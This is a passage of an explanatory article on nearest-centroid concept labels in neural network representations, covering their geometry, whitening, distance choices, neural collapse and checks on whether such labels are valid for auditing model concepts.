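# Nearest-centroid concept labels in learned representations and their validity for auditing model concepts

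## What a nearest-centroid label is and what an audit asks of it

A nearest-centroid concept label names the concept whose average internal representation lies closest to a neural network's representation of a given input. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model distinguishes Argentina from Chile. The auditor collects sentences about each country, runs them through the model, records the numbers the model computes internally, and averages them by country. The auditor then labels a new sentence with the country whose average is closest to the model's representation of that sentence. Auditors use such labels to map which concepts a model has and which ones it confuses, and sometimes to argue that it lacks a concept. The method takes little compute because averaging is the only fitting it requires.

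### Representations, concepts and centroids

A neural network processes its input in a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list. The list that a layer computes for an input is the input's representation at that layer. In Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba, the list has 4,096 numbers. Each representation is therefore a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, so two representations can be near each other or far apart.

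The accuracy of nearest-centroid labels depends on the layer they are computed from. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports the rule's accuracy after every layer of TabICLv2, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Across 49 datasets, the rule labelled 73.5% of cases correctly using the representations entering a stack of twelve layers and 85.4% using those leaving it. The complete model reached 86.4%.

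In this kind of audit, a concept is a category that the auditor defines by examples, such as "country: Argentina" or "sentence about causation", and the calculation uses no verbal definition. The auditor is therefore free to group examples that have little in common. In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) passed photographs of animals and vehicles through an image model and attached nonsense words from Lewis Carroll, such as "mimsy", to single categories or to pairs of them, including dissimilar pairs. "Frog or truck" is a valid concept in this sense, and it has an average like any other concept.

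Each example has a label before the audit starts, called its reference label. It can come from human annotators, from a dataset, or from the model's own answers, and a disagreement with it means something different in each case. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes data labels from model labels and uses model labels because they "directly probe model representations and decision processes". If a model takes a sentence about Chile to be about Argentina, the sentence counts towards Chile's average under data labels and towards Argentina's under model labels.

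The average itself is the centroid. For a concept $c$ with $n_c$ examples, whose representations are $z_1, \dots, z_{n_c}$, the centroid is

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c} z_i .$$

The nearest-centroid rule gives a representation $z$ the label

$$\hat{c}(z) = \arg\min_c \, d(z, \mu_c),$$

that is, the concept $c$ that makes the distance $d$ between $z$ and the centroid of $c$ as small as possible. Take a toy space of two dimensions. Three sentences about Argentina have the representations (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 3), so their centroid is (2, 4). The centroid for Chile is (6, 1). A new sentence at (3, 2) lies about 2.2 from Argentina and 3.2 from Chile, and gets the label "Argentina".

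With straight-line distance, the points equally far from two centroids form a flat boundary halfway between them. The rule divides the whole space into cells, one per concept, each containing the points closest to that concept's centroid, a pattern called a Voronoi tessellation. Since the cells cover the whole space, the rule labels even irrelevant inputs. In the audit of Argentina and Chile, it would label a bread recipe as one of the two countries unless the auditor adds an option to abstain.

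A centroid also omits much of what a model may represent about a concept, because it gives the average position of the examples but not their spread. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts such as animals or countries inside language models, informally describes a concept representation as a geometric object that "captures the boundaries of and variance within a semantic concept". Its candidates include single directions, flat subspaces and curved surfaces.

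### Where the rule comes from

The nearest-centroid rule is decades older than today's language models. In document retrieval it is called the Rocchio classifier, after Rocchio's method of relevance feedback, which shifts a search query towards the average of the documents a user has marked as relevant. The classifier represents each document as a list of word weights, which are high for words that are frequent in that document and rare elsewhere. It averages the documents on each subject to get a centroid, then assigns a new document the subject of the nearest centroid. Biostatisticians later used a variant to distinguish types of tumour by gene activity.

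Psychologists reached a similar view by studying people. Prototype theories, which Eleanor Rosch's experiments made prominent in the 1970s, hold that people judge whether something belongs to a category by its resemblance to a typical member, so a robin counts as a better bird than a penguin. Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposed that a natural concept occupies a convex region of a conceptual space, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. According to *The Conceptual VAE* (2022), which builds a formal model on his framework, he based this on cognitive experiments, including evidence on how people divide up the space of colours, and on the relative ease of learning convex regions. Tětková and colleagues note that sorting by closeness to prototypes always produces convex regions. But a space can also be divided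 into convex regions in many ways that don't involve averages, so the roughly convex regions that Tětková and colleagues found in networks for images, sound and text meet a weaker condition than a nearest-centroid label requires. Gärdenfors's claim is also about human concepts, so it makes the nearest-centroid rule reasonable to try on a language model but doesn't guarantee that it will work there.

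The best-known version in modern machine learning is the prototypical network, which Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) introduced in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* to recognise new classes from a handful of examples. The network computes a representation of each example, averages the representations in each class to get a prototype, and assigns a new input to the class with the nearest prototype. On a test with five image classes and five examples of each, it scored 68.2%, against 60.6% for the best earlier method in their comparison. Snell et al. conjectured that such a simple rule is enough because the network can learn everything complicated beforehand, while it forms the representation.

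That conjecture depends on training. Snell and colleagues trained their network to place each example nearer to its own class mean than to the others. An auditor usually works on a finished model that nobody trained for this purpose, so the auditor has to find out whether its concepts form clusters around their means.

### Readability, arrangement and use

An auditor who writes that a model "has" a concept may mean that some classifier can recover the concept from the representation, that the examples are arranged so that their centroids reveal the concept, or that the model's output depends on the concept. Nearest-centroid labels directly test whether the examples are arranged this way.

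Auditors usually test whether a concept is readable from a model's representations by fitting a probe, which is any simple classifier trained on those representations. The nearest-centroid rule is itself a probe. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) includes a version among its probe architectures that compares an input's similarity to two class centroids. Nearest-centroid labels that are accurate on fresh examples therefore also show that the concept is readable. If the labels are inaccurate, a different probe may still succeed, so the failure alone doesn't show that the concept is missing.

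Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* how far readability and arrangement can diverge. They ran three chat models through conversations under 30 hand-written personas, then tried to recover the persona from the representation in two ways. One was a linear probe, which learns a weight for every number in the representation. The other was a vote among the labelled examples pointing in the most similar direction. The scores below are AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member; guessing gives 0.5.

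| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Nearest neighbours, full representation | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Nearest neighbours, ten directions chosen with the help of the labels | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |

On Qwen, nearest neighbours did barely better than guessing, although a linear probe could find the persona. Much of the gap between the two methods disappeared when Sun and colleagues kept only ten directions that the probe had picked out. Keeping ten directions chosen for their large variance, without regard to the labels, didn't help at all. Most of the variation in these representations seems to have been unrelated to persona and to have dominated the similarities between them. The gap also depends on the material, and was at most 0.09 for the sentiment of single sentences. Sun and colleagues tested neighbours. Centroids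 could have done somewhat better, since averaging removes noise, but in the full space they face the same irrelevant variation.

Vera's nonsense words show a different way for arrangement to fail. The rule did best on single categories. On pairs, it did worse as the two categories lay further apart in the image model's space, and it came close to chance on the most distant pairs. This is expected, because the average of frogs and trucks falls between the two, where there may be neither. Vera then ran a pre-registered test on pairs for which closeness in the model's space and closeness in meaning disagreed. Closeness in the model's space predicted accuracy, and closeness in meaning added no detectable explanatory power. The rule can therefore fail on a concept that is coherent to the auditor if the model places its members far apart.

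None of this shows whether a model uses a category, since a model can arrange its representations by a category without acting on it. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports an example from six language models processing numerals. Their representations warped at the boundaries where numbers gain a digit, as between 9 and 10, but this geometric effect could occur without the behavioural effect that psychologists look for in people. To test use, an auditor has to change the representation and observe the output. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes a method that attaches readable concept names to a text classifier's internal dimensions, and it checks whether the names fit separately from whether the classifier uses the dimensions. Automated reviewers compare each name with the text excerpts behind it. Interventions on chosen dimensions are then compared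 with interventions on random ones to test whether the classifier relies on the chosen ones.

Appapogu and colleagues tested whole concepts by intervening on the model's representation. They drew points from the region that a method had identified as, for instance, "animals", mixed them into the representation while the model was writing, and checked whether the text turned to animals. Flat subspaces that pass through a concept's mean steered the models more reliably than single directions or subspaces through the origin, and much of the advantage came from the subspace's position rather than its orientation. These steering results are some evidence that the location a centroid records affects later layers. However, no method consistently did better than asking for the concept in the prompt.

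In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied readability, arrangement and use together. They gave eleven language models questions with correct and incorrect answers and looked for the concept "this answer is correct". Linear probes recovered it with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.97. Distance to two centroids came within 0.02 of a linear probe, but only after a projection onto two to eight directions chosen with the help of the labels. In the full representation, the difference between the two means still gave an AUC of 0.72 to 0.91. To test use, they added the probe's direction to the representations of Qwen2-7B as it generated answers. A strong push one way raised its error rate from 56% to 61%, and a strong push the other way lowered it to 52%, while random directions moved it by less than one point. The model therefore does use something along that direction, though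 most of its errors remained. Because the push followed the probe's direction and not the line between the centroids, the evidence of use strictly applies only to the probe's direction.

### A measurement of the model, or a substitute for annotators

A nearest-centroid label can serve two purposes. An audit uses it to measure how the model arranges its concepts, so the reference labels stay fixed and a mismatch with them is a finding about the model. Researchers also use it as a cheap substitute for human annotation. The model is then only a tool, and a mismatch with a careful human coder counts as an error. Unlike an auditor, a researcher who sees too many errors can switch to another model.

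Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, use the rule as a measurement. They ran simple stories through six Qwen3 models of increasing size and took the representation just before each occurrence of 320 common words. The reference label was the word that came next, so they needed no annotators. They then compared each occurrence with all 320 centroids, leaving that occurrence out of the averages. They scored each comparison by the dot product with the centroid scaled to unit length, which is closely related to the distance rule. The share of correct labels rose from 41% in the smallest model to 57% in the largest, while chance is about 0.3%. Shuffled labels score near chance under this method, which is good evidence that the results reflect real structure in the representations. In the largest model, the strongest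 competitors of "happy" included "proud" and "glad", and those of "forest" included "park" and "garden". An auditor would read these as concepts that lie close together in the model.

*A Framework for Deductive Semantic Content Analysis at Scale in Science Education* (Mjaaland, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) tests nearest-centroid labels as a substitute for human coding of survey answers. Physics students had written 2,899 short answers on why repeated measurements in an experiment spread out, and human coders had sorted them into limitations of the experiment, physical principles, statistics, and "other". The researchers picked a few typical answers for each category, averaged their representations in an off-the-shelf text model to get a centroid, and gave each remaining answer the category of the nearest centroid. With "other" excluded and 28 typical answers per run, agreement with the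 human codes averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Two human coders had reached 0.85 on a sample of 40 answers. The method's agreement may be slightly inflated, because the team had already used distances between representations to find inconsistent human codes and had changed 153 of them. Several of the researchers hold equity in a company that develops text-analysis tools of this kind.

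Kappa fell to between 0.38 and 0.46 when the "other" category was included again. Mjaaland and colleagues attribute the drop to the category itself, which collects answers that fit nowhere else and so have no common centre for a centroid to represent. Retraining the text models on 93 labelled answers raised kappa to between 0.50 and 0.53. Retraining is a sensible way to improve a coding tool, but it would defeat the purpose of an audit because the retrained model is no longer the model under examination.

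An audit can go wrong when it uses the same labels in both roles. An auditor without enough annotations might label a large set of sentences by nearest centroid, then later use those labels as reference labels when testing the same model at the same layer. The test would then compare the model's geometry with itself, and the high agreement would be very weak evidence that the model's concepts match anyone else's.

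## Making the labels: examples, layer, distance and the option to abstain

Before computing a centroid, the auditor has to choose whether to label the examples with reference labels from outside the model or with the model's own answers. The model's own answers can give tidier clusters. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) found that centroids built from language models' own answers to factual questions fitted fresh questions better than centroids built from the correct answers. But an auditor who wants to know where the model confuses Argentina with Chile needs outside labels, because every misreading counts as correct when the model's own answers are the labels.

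The number of examples also matters, since a centroid is an estimate. The average of $n$ independent examples lies at an expected squared distance of $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/n$ from the true mean, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the concept's examples and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the variance summed over all coordinates. With 128 coordinates of variance 1, a centroid from five examples is off by about 5.1 units and one from 500 examples by about 0.5. Rana's minimum was five questions about at least three different subjects. The condition on subjects is sensible, because five rewordings of a question about one Argentine footballer would give a centroid for the footballer rather than the intended concept. Concepts with few examples have noisier centroids, so the auditor should draw the same number of examples for each concept or correct for the difference.

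### Layer and token position

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a representation for every token at every layer. A 20-token sentence in a 36-layer model therefore has 720 representations, and the auditor has to pick one or average several.

Most language models read from left to right, so only the last token's representation can reflect the whole input. The model also produces its next word from that position, so it is the natural choice when the concept is an answer. Averaging over all tokens suits a topic that runs through a passage, but it dilutes a concept that shows up in only a few of them. The same choice arises in speech research, where *A Native-Reference Phone-Class Geometry for Second-Language Pronunciation Analysis* (2026) computes centroids for speech sounds in two ways, averaging over either the sound itself or a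 longer stretch that includes its neighbours.

Averaging over tokens in a language model can also make distances between sentences depend partly on their lengths. According to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), abnormally large values occur in a few fixed dimensions, mostly at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. Suppose the first token has the value 1,000 in one dimension and all other tokens are near 0. The average is then about 100 for a 10-token sentence and 50 for a 20-token sentence. Leaving the first token and the punctuation out of the average avoids most of this effect.

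The rule's accuracy in TabICLv2 rose by about 12 percentage points across a single stack of layers, so choosing a layer arbitrarily can make a model look worse at a concept than it is. The auditor can try every layer and keep the best one, but should choose it using different examples from those used to report accuracy. The best of 36 noisy scores is partly due to luck, so reporting it overstates how well the labels work.

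### Centring and whitening

Distances between raw representations can depend almost entirely on a few dimensions. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each dimension contributes to the cosine similarity of random pairs of tokens in four early language models, GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, whose representations have 768 dimensions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two representations, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In two late layers of XLNet, a single dimension contributed about 99% or more of the average similarity. When they deleted one dimension from XLNet's last layer, similarities computed from the remaining 767 explained only about 3% of the variance in the original similarities. They reached similar conclusions for straight-line distance.

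They then set single dimensions to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated the similarities were not the ones that mattered most to the predictions. An audit based on raw distances could therefore describe one or two dimensions that the model hardly uses. These are old models, but *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports outlier dimensions in the last layer of many modern models and finds that they serve a heuristic of predicting frequent words. In Pythia-12B, most of these dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers, so the auditor has to fit any correction separately at each layer.

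The mildest correction is centring, which subtracts the average of all representations from each one. It changes angles but not straight-line distances, because every point moves by the same amount. Standardising also divides each dimension by its standard deviation. In the models Timkey and van Schijndel tested, standardising brought similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity and removed an apparent decline in quality in the later layers. An auditor who compares layers by raw distance could mistake such a decline for the loss of a concept.

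Whitening goes further and gives every direction the same variance, including directions that combine several dimensions. The usual recipe starts with principal component analysis, which finds the directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ along which the representations vary most, with variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$. With $m$ as the average of all representations, the new coordinates of $z$ are

$$w_i = \frac{v_i \cdot (z - m)}{\sqrt{\lambda_i + \varepsilon}} .$$

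The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the division from over-amplifying directions with almost no variance. *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026) sets it to $10^{-5}$ and reduces 768 dimensions to 256 directions, which hold 99.7% of the variance. Rana kept 128 directions and moved each variance 10% of the way towards the average.

Dropping the low-variance directions reduces noise and the number of examples needed, but it can also remove the concept. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues, 2026) used a linear probe to identify cultivated land from a 64-number representation of satellite data for each 10-metre square in parts of Maine. The first 43 directions held 99% of the variance, but the probe kept improving with more directions, reaching 92.3% accuracy with all 64. An auditor who finds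 no concept after cutting down to 128 directions should repeat the test with more.

### Distance and the shape of the boundaries

Expanding the squared straight-line, or Euclidean, distance shows what kind of classifier the rule is:

$$\|z-\mu_c\|^2 = \|z\|^2 - 2\,z\cdot\mu_c + \|\mu_c\|^2 .$$

The term $\|z\|^2$ is the same for every concept, so it can't affect which one is nearest. Minimising the distance therefore amounts to maximising

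$$s_c(z) = z\cdot\mu_c - \tfrac12\|\mu_c\|^2 .$$

This score is linear in $z$, so two concepts $b$ and $c$ tie on the flat surface $z\cdot(\mu_b-\mu_c) = \tfrac12(\|\mu_b\|^2-\|\mu_c\|^2)$. The nearest-centroid rule is therefore a linear classifier whose weights come from averages, whereas an ordinary linear probe learns its weights by reducing its errors.

No rule is more accurate than nearest-centroid labelling when all concepts are equally frequent and their examples have the same round spread. This means that the density of examples around each centroid is the same decreasing function $f$ of distance. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an example at $z$ belongs to concept $c$ is then proportional to $f(\|z-\mu_c\|)$, so the nearest concept is also the most probable. If one concept is more frequent, the best boundary shifts towards the rarer one. If the spreads differ, the best boundary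 is generally curved and the rule loses accuracy.

Real concepts rarely have a round spread, but they may share an elongated one. If each concept has a normal distribution with the same within-class covariance $\Sigma$, which describes the scatter of examples around their own centroid, the log-probability of concept $c$ is, up to a constant,

$$\log \pi_c - \tfrac12\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c),$$

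where $\pi_c$ is the concept's frequency. The product after the ½ is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts distance in standard deviations and allows for correlations between dimensions. Multiplying every representation by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ turns it into ordinary squared distance. Whitening by the within-class covariance and then taking the nearest centroid is therefore linear discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method, for the case of equally frequent classes.

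The choice of distance can change the label. For example, three equally frequent concepts have centroids A (0, 0), B (4, 0) and C (0, 3), and the point to be labeled is (2.4, 1.6). Within each concept, examples have a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, and the axes are uncorrelated. In raw distance, the point is nearest to B. Dividing each axis by its standard deviation moves the point to (1.2, 3.2), B to (2, 0) and C to (0, 6), which makes C the nearest. The point is 1.6 away from B on the second axis, which is 3.2 standard deviations.

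| Measure | A | B | C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, raw | 8.32 | 5.12 | 7.72 | B |
| Squared distance, whitened by within-class covariance | 11.68 | 10.88 | 9.28 | C |
| Squared distance, whitened by total covariance | 2.79 | 1.20 | 1.24 | B |
| Cosine similarity, raw (higher is closer) | undefined | 0.83 | 0.55 | B |

The third row uses the covariance of all examples together, ignoring their labels, as the principal-component recipe does. The label changes back to B by a small margin. Total covariance includes the differences between the centroids as well as the scatter around them, so whitening by it compresses the directions that separate the concepts. Whitening by the scatter alone requires labels and enough examples to estimate it. *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach* (2026), a method for classifying images when few of them have labels, pools the scatter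 of all classes for this reason.

With only two equally frequent concepts the two kinds of whitening place the boundary identically. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, prove for this case that after whitening by the total covariance the line between the centroids has exactly the direction of the best least-squares linear probe. With unlimited data, the gap between such a probe and the centroid rule would therefore disappear. Real data are limited, and Luthra and colleagues also bound the rule's expected error with $m$ examples per concept:

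$$\text{error} \;\le\; 1-B+\frac{r-B}{m}+\frac{1-B}{1-B+2mB} .$$

Here $r$ is the number of dimensions after whitening and $B$ is the share of the label's variance that the best linear probe can explain. For $r = 128$ and $B = 0.9$, the bound is 0.23 with 1,000 examples per concept. With 100 examples, it exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. The actual error may be far lower, but the formula shows a drawback of whitening, which gives every irrelevant direction the same weight as the relevant one, so each adds noise to the centroids. If a centroid rule fails with a few dozen whitened examples, the cause may be that there are too few of them.

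Cosine similarity is the main alternative to these distances. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) uses angles to detect harmful prompts. It argues that a representation's direction encodes meaning and its length encodes intensity, and that length grows from layer to layer. The growth doesn't matter in an audit of one layer. The claim about intensity depends on a hypothesis about how models store concepts, and it would count against cosine for concepts that differ in degree, such as mild and severe pain, because cosine ignores length. Cosine also depends on where the origin lies. In the example, A is at the origin and so has no direction, but centring would give it one.

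Cosine makes most sense when all representations have the same length by construction, as in the satellite data. Length then contains no information about single examples, but the centroids still differ in length because examples that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. Straight-line distance is therefore biased toward classes with short centroids, through the term $-\tfrac12\|\mu_c\|^2$. For example, a point at right angles to all centroids is closest to the shortest one. *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach* compares directions partly to avoid this bias.

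### The link to concept vectors

With two concepts, the rule projects $z$ onto the difference $\mu_2-\mu_1$ and compares the result with a threshold. Researchers also use this difference in means as a concept vector, a direction in the representation space that stands for one concept. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept Activation Vectors* that several methods for computing such vectors give nearly the same direction. PatternCAV uses the difference in means itself. FastCAV subtracts the mean of all examples from the mean of the concept's examples, which gives the same direction with a different length. Ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, approaches that direction as the penalty grows if the two classes are the same size.

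Schnoor and colleagues also warn that a concept vector can depend strongly on the non-concept examples, which researchers choose rather arbitrarily. An audit that tests "Argentina" against "everything else" has the same weakness, because the centroid for "everything else" depends on which examples the auditor includes. Changing those examples can change the label even if the model stays the same.

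Some practical evidence supports the difference in means as a description of what models use. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, tried to make three vision-language models report the wrong colour, for instance a blue rose when the picture showed a red one. Vectors made by subtracting the overall mean from each colour's centroid did this more reliably than vectors from trained probes. But the direction works better for some concepts than for others. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality and found that adding the vector changed a model's behaviour more reliably when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the difference-in-means line. An auditor can also plot this separation as an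 easy check.

### Leaving an example unlabelled

A distance threshold withholds the label when even the nearest centroid is too far away. It is meant for inputs that belong to none of the concepts, such as the bread recipe in an audit of countries. Adding a centroid for "other" is a poor substitute, because irrelevant inputs have no common centre, as Mjaaland and colleagues found with their survey answers. A required margin withholds the label when the two nearest centroids are almost equally far away, which catches inputs that fall between concepts.

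The point in the worked example would fail both tests if they were reasonably strict. After whitening by the within-class covariance, its squared distance from C is 9.28. Under a normal distribution in two dimensions, only $e^{-9.28/2}$, or about 1%, of C's examples lie that far out. The margin is also thin, since the distances give probabilities of 57% for C, 26% for B and 17% for A if the concepts are equally frequent. A margin test alone would accept the point (40, 0) as B. That point lies 18 standard deviations from B, further than any plausible example, but the other centroids are so much further away that B's probability is practically 100%.

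Thresholds from a two-dimensional example don't carry over to real representations. In 128 whitened dimensions, the squared distance of a typical example from its own centroid is around 128, so a squared distance of 9.28 would be suspiciously small. The auditor can instead measure how far held-out examples of each concept lie from its centroid and set the threshold at, for example, the distance that covers 95% of them. The examples must be held out because those used to compute the centroid pulled it towards themselves. If the auditor uses angles, the largest cosine similarity to any centroid can replace distance. *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment* computes that score for 40 clusters, along with the entropy of the similarities, which is high when an input resembles many clusters about equally.

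A stricter threshold usually raises accuracy by leaving the hard cases unlabelled. Accuracy on the labelled examples therefore means little unless the auditor also reports what share of all examples got a label.

### Final layers and neural collapse

The rule often works well on the final layer of a network trained to sort inputs into classes. Papyan, Han and Donoho described the reason in 2020 and named it neural collapse. It appears when training continues after the network labels nearly all its training examples correctly. As *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) summarises it, the representations of each class shrink towards their mean, the means spread out evenly, the output weights line up with the means, and the network chooses the class with the nearest mean. The last property follows from the others. The means all have the same length when measured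 from their common centre, so $\tfrac12\|\mu_c\|^2$ is the same for every class. If the weights are proportional to the means and the output layer adds the same constant for each class, the largest output and the largest $s_c(z)$ belong to the same class.

This explanation covers only the classes the network trained on, and *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) stresses that the definitions of collapse apply only to the training data. According to *Hypernym Bias* (2025), researchers observe collapse only when accuracy on a balanced training set reaches 100%, and a collapsed layer contains no information about how classes nest. In a fully collapsed classifier of animals and vehicles, a husky would be as far from a beagle as from a truck. The layer would also lose concepts that vary within a class. If all huskies had the same representation, no probe on that layer could detect whether a husky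 was asleep. The auditor would have to look at earlier layers, where *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that collapse is weaker.

Language models don't collapse in this way. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) measured representations just before the last layer in 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. He grouped the representations by the token that came next and sorted those tokens into ten broad categories. Differences between categories accounted for only 4–12% of the variance, and differences between contexts of the same token accounted for 79–91%, apart from one outlying model. Abrahao argues that further training wouldn't remove this variance between contexts, because the model needs the context to choose between words in the same category. He proves a version of the claim for categories of two words.

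Labels can still be accurate when concepts explain only a small share of the variance. In Luthra and colleagues' analysis, the scatter within two concepts can stay large even when a linear probe separates them perfectly, as long as the scatter along the line between their centroids is small. But the scatter along that line isn't guaranteed to be small for any given concept. In their example, a model that learns from photographs of faces with randomly altered colours might preserve whether a person is smiling but lose the colour of their hair.

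The crude rule can do well when the representations happen to be arranged in a way that suits it, as in the satellite data. Mughees and colleagues averaged the representations of cultivated and of non-cultivated land, scaled both averages to length 1, and gave each square of land the label with the higher cosine similarity. The two centroids were 42 degrees apart, and the labels agreed with an official crop map on 90.2% of squares. Trained classifiers, including large ensembles of decision trees, reached 93.5% to 93.75% on held-out land. Mughees and colleagues report the 90.2% both for their whole dataset and among the held-out results, so the centroids may include some of the scored squares, but this should matter little because the method computes only two averages over so many squares. It matters more that most of the land is not cultivated, so calling every square "non-cultivated" would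 already score between 78% and 82%.

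## Checking that the labels are valid

Nearest-centroid labels can match the reference labels for reasons unrelated to the concept. For example, the examples used to compute the centroids may include near copies of the test sentences, or the labels may follow spelling instead of meaning. An auditor can rule out such reasons one at a time. It makes sense to start with checks that need only the existing examples, and to move on to checks that need new examples or changes to the running model only if the labels pass.

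Rana ran most of these checks on one dataset, so the study is a useful worked example. Four open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,256 factual questions, whose answers were drawn from 62 countries, cities, languages and sports. The reference label was the answer the model gave. At every layer, Rana whitened the representation at the last token of the prompt and found the nearest centroid among answers of the same kind, so a question about citizenship could only be labeled with a country. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of correct labels jumped from 32% to 71% in a single layer. In the other three models, it also jumped at a single layer, between the middle of the network and about 70% of its depth. The study is a single-author preprint, so its results need replication, but Rana has released the code and data.

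### Splitting the examples by subject

The auditor should compute the centroids from one set of examples and score the labels on another, splitting the examples by subject rather than at random. Suppose two questions ask for Lionel Messi's country in different words. A random split can put one in the set used to compute Argentina's centroid and the other in the test set. The test question then gets the right label partly because the centroid includes a reworded version of the same question.

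This matters most when centroids average only a few examples. Suppose a model doesn't distinguish two concepts at all, so all their examples come from the same round cloud in 128 whitened dimensions, with variance 1 in each. If each centroid averages $n$ examples, a fresh example has an expected squared distance of $128(1+1/n)$ from either centroid. If one centroid includes an exact copy of the example, the expected squared distance to that centroid falls to $128(1-1/n)$. For $n=5$, the smallest number Rana accepted, the two values are 153.6 and 102.4. The rule would nearly always assign the label of the centroid with the copy, and the audit would report a distinction that doesn't exist.

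Rana's data contained many near copies, because each model was given 2,256 plain questions, 4,323 rewordings and 9,024 multiple-choice versions, which listed each question's four options in four different orders. Rana therefore split the data by subject and used only subjects with unique names. Rana then divided the training subjects in half again to locate the jump, so the test questions did not influence the choice of layer.

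### Errors by concept

Overall accuracy can be high even when the rule mislabels most examples of one concept. The auditor should therefore look at the confusion matrix, a table of how often the examples of each concept received each label. The matrix below is invented and covers 1,000 held-out sentences.

| Reference label | Labelled Argentina | Labelled Chile | Labelled Uruguay | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
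| Argentina (800 sentences) | 760 | 30 | 10 | 95% |
| Chile (150) | 50 | 90 | 10 | 60% |
| Uruguay (50) | 25 | 5 | 20 | 40% |

Recall is the share of a concept's examples that got the right label. The rule labelled 87% of these sentences correctly, mostly because 800 of them were about Argentina. Balanced accuracy, the average of the three recalls, is only 65%. The matrix also shows that 25 of the 30 mislabelled sentences about Uruguay got the label "Argentina". Only half of the 40 sentences labelled "Uruguay" were about Uruguay, although that share would change if the sample had a different mix of countries.

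Recall estimates for a small class are imprecise. With 50 independent sentences, the 95% margin on Uruguay's 40% recall is about plus or minus 14 percentage points, and it is wider if several sentences share a subject. Rana allowed for this by resampling whole subjects instead of single questions. Rana also reported accuracy separately for each kind of answer. At 90% of the network's depth, the labels were right for 89–94% of questions about countries, cities and languages, but for 63–90% of those about sports, depending on the model.

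Balanced accuracies for different sets of concepts don't show which set matters more in a model. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives an example from wav2vec2-base, a speech model. Probes identified the speaker with a balanced accuracy of 94.5% and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. These scores measure how well a classifier can recover each kind of information, so they don't show that speaker identity shapes the representation more.

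### A second annotator as the ceiling

Human reference labels contain mistakes and judgement calls, so an auditor can't normally expect nearest-centroid labels to match them better than a second careful annotator would. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) proposed agreement between annotators as an approximate upper bound on a classifier's performance, and compared the two for tweets in 13 languages. For Albanian and Spanish, the classifier did barely better than chance, but its score was very close to the annotators' agreement with each other. When this happens, the auditor should improve the human labels before attributing the low score to the model.

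The usual measure for two annotators is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of examples on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. The ceiling is also an estimate, and a rough one when it rests on as few examples as the 40 answers in Mjaaland and colleagues' comparison of two coders.

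Kappa can be low even when annotators rarely disagree. Suppose each of two annotators marks 5% of sentences as being about causation, and they agree on 92% of all sentences. Chance agreement is $0.95^2+0.05^2=0.905$, so kappa is only 0.16. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators all agreed on 84% of items, but Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators, was 0.25, and its confidence interval included zero. Gwet's AC1, a measure less sensitive to skewed labels, was 0.88. An auditor should therefore report the raw agreement next to kappa. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, also recommends confidence intervals and an analysis of where annotators disagree.

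The ceiling set by agreement between raters doesn't hold if all the reference labels come from one person or team, because a classifier can learn their habits. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) found this with recordings of brain activity that doctors had sorted into normal and abnormal. On a dataset labelled by one team, the models exceeded the usual agreement between raters. Nearest-centroid labels could also exceed it, since centroids computed from one team's labels would reflect that team's habits.

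Rana needed no second annotator for the main result, because the model's reply was the reference label. The correct answers came from Wikidata, a public database. A manual check found that its labels for whether a person spoke Hindi were unreliable, so Rana dropped them.

### Shuffled labels, plain text and untrained networks as floors

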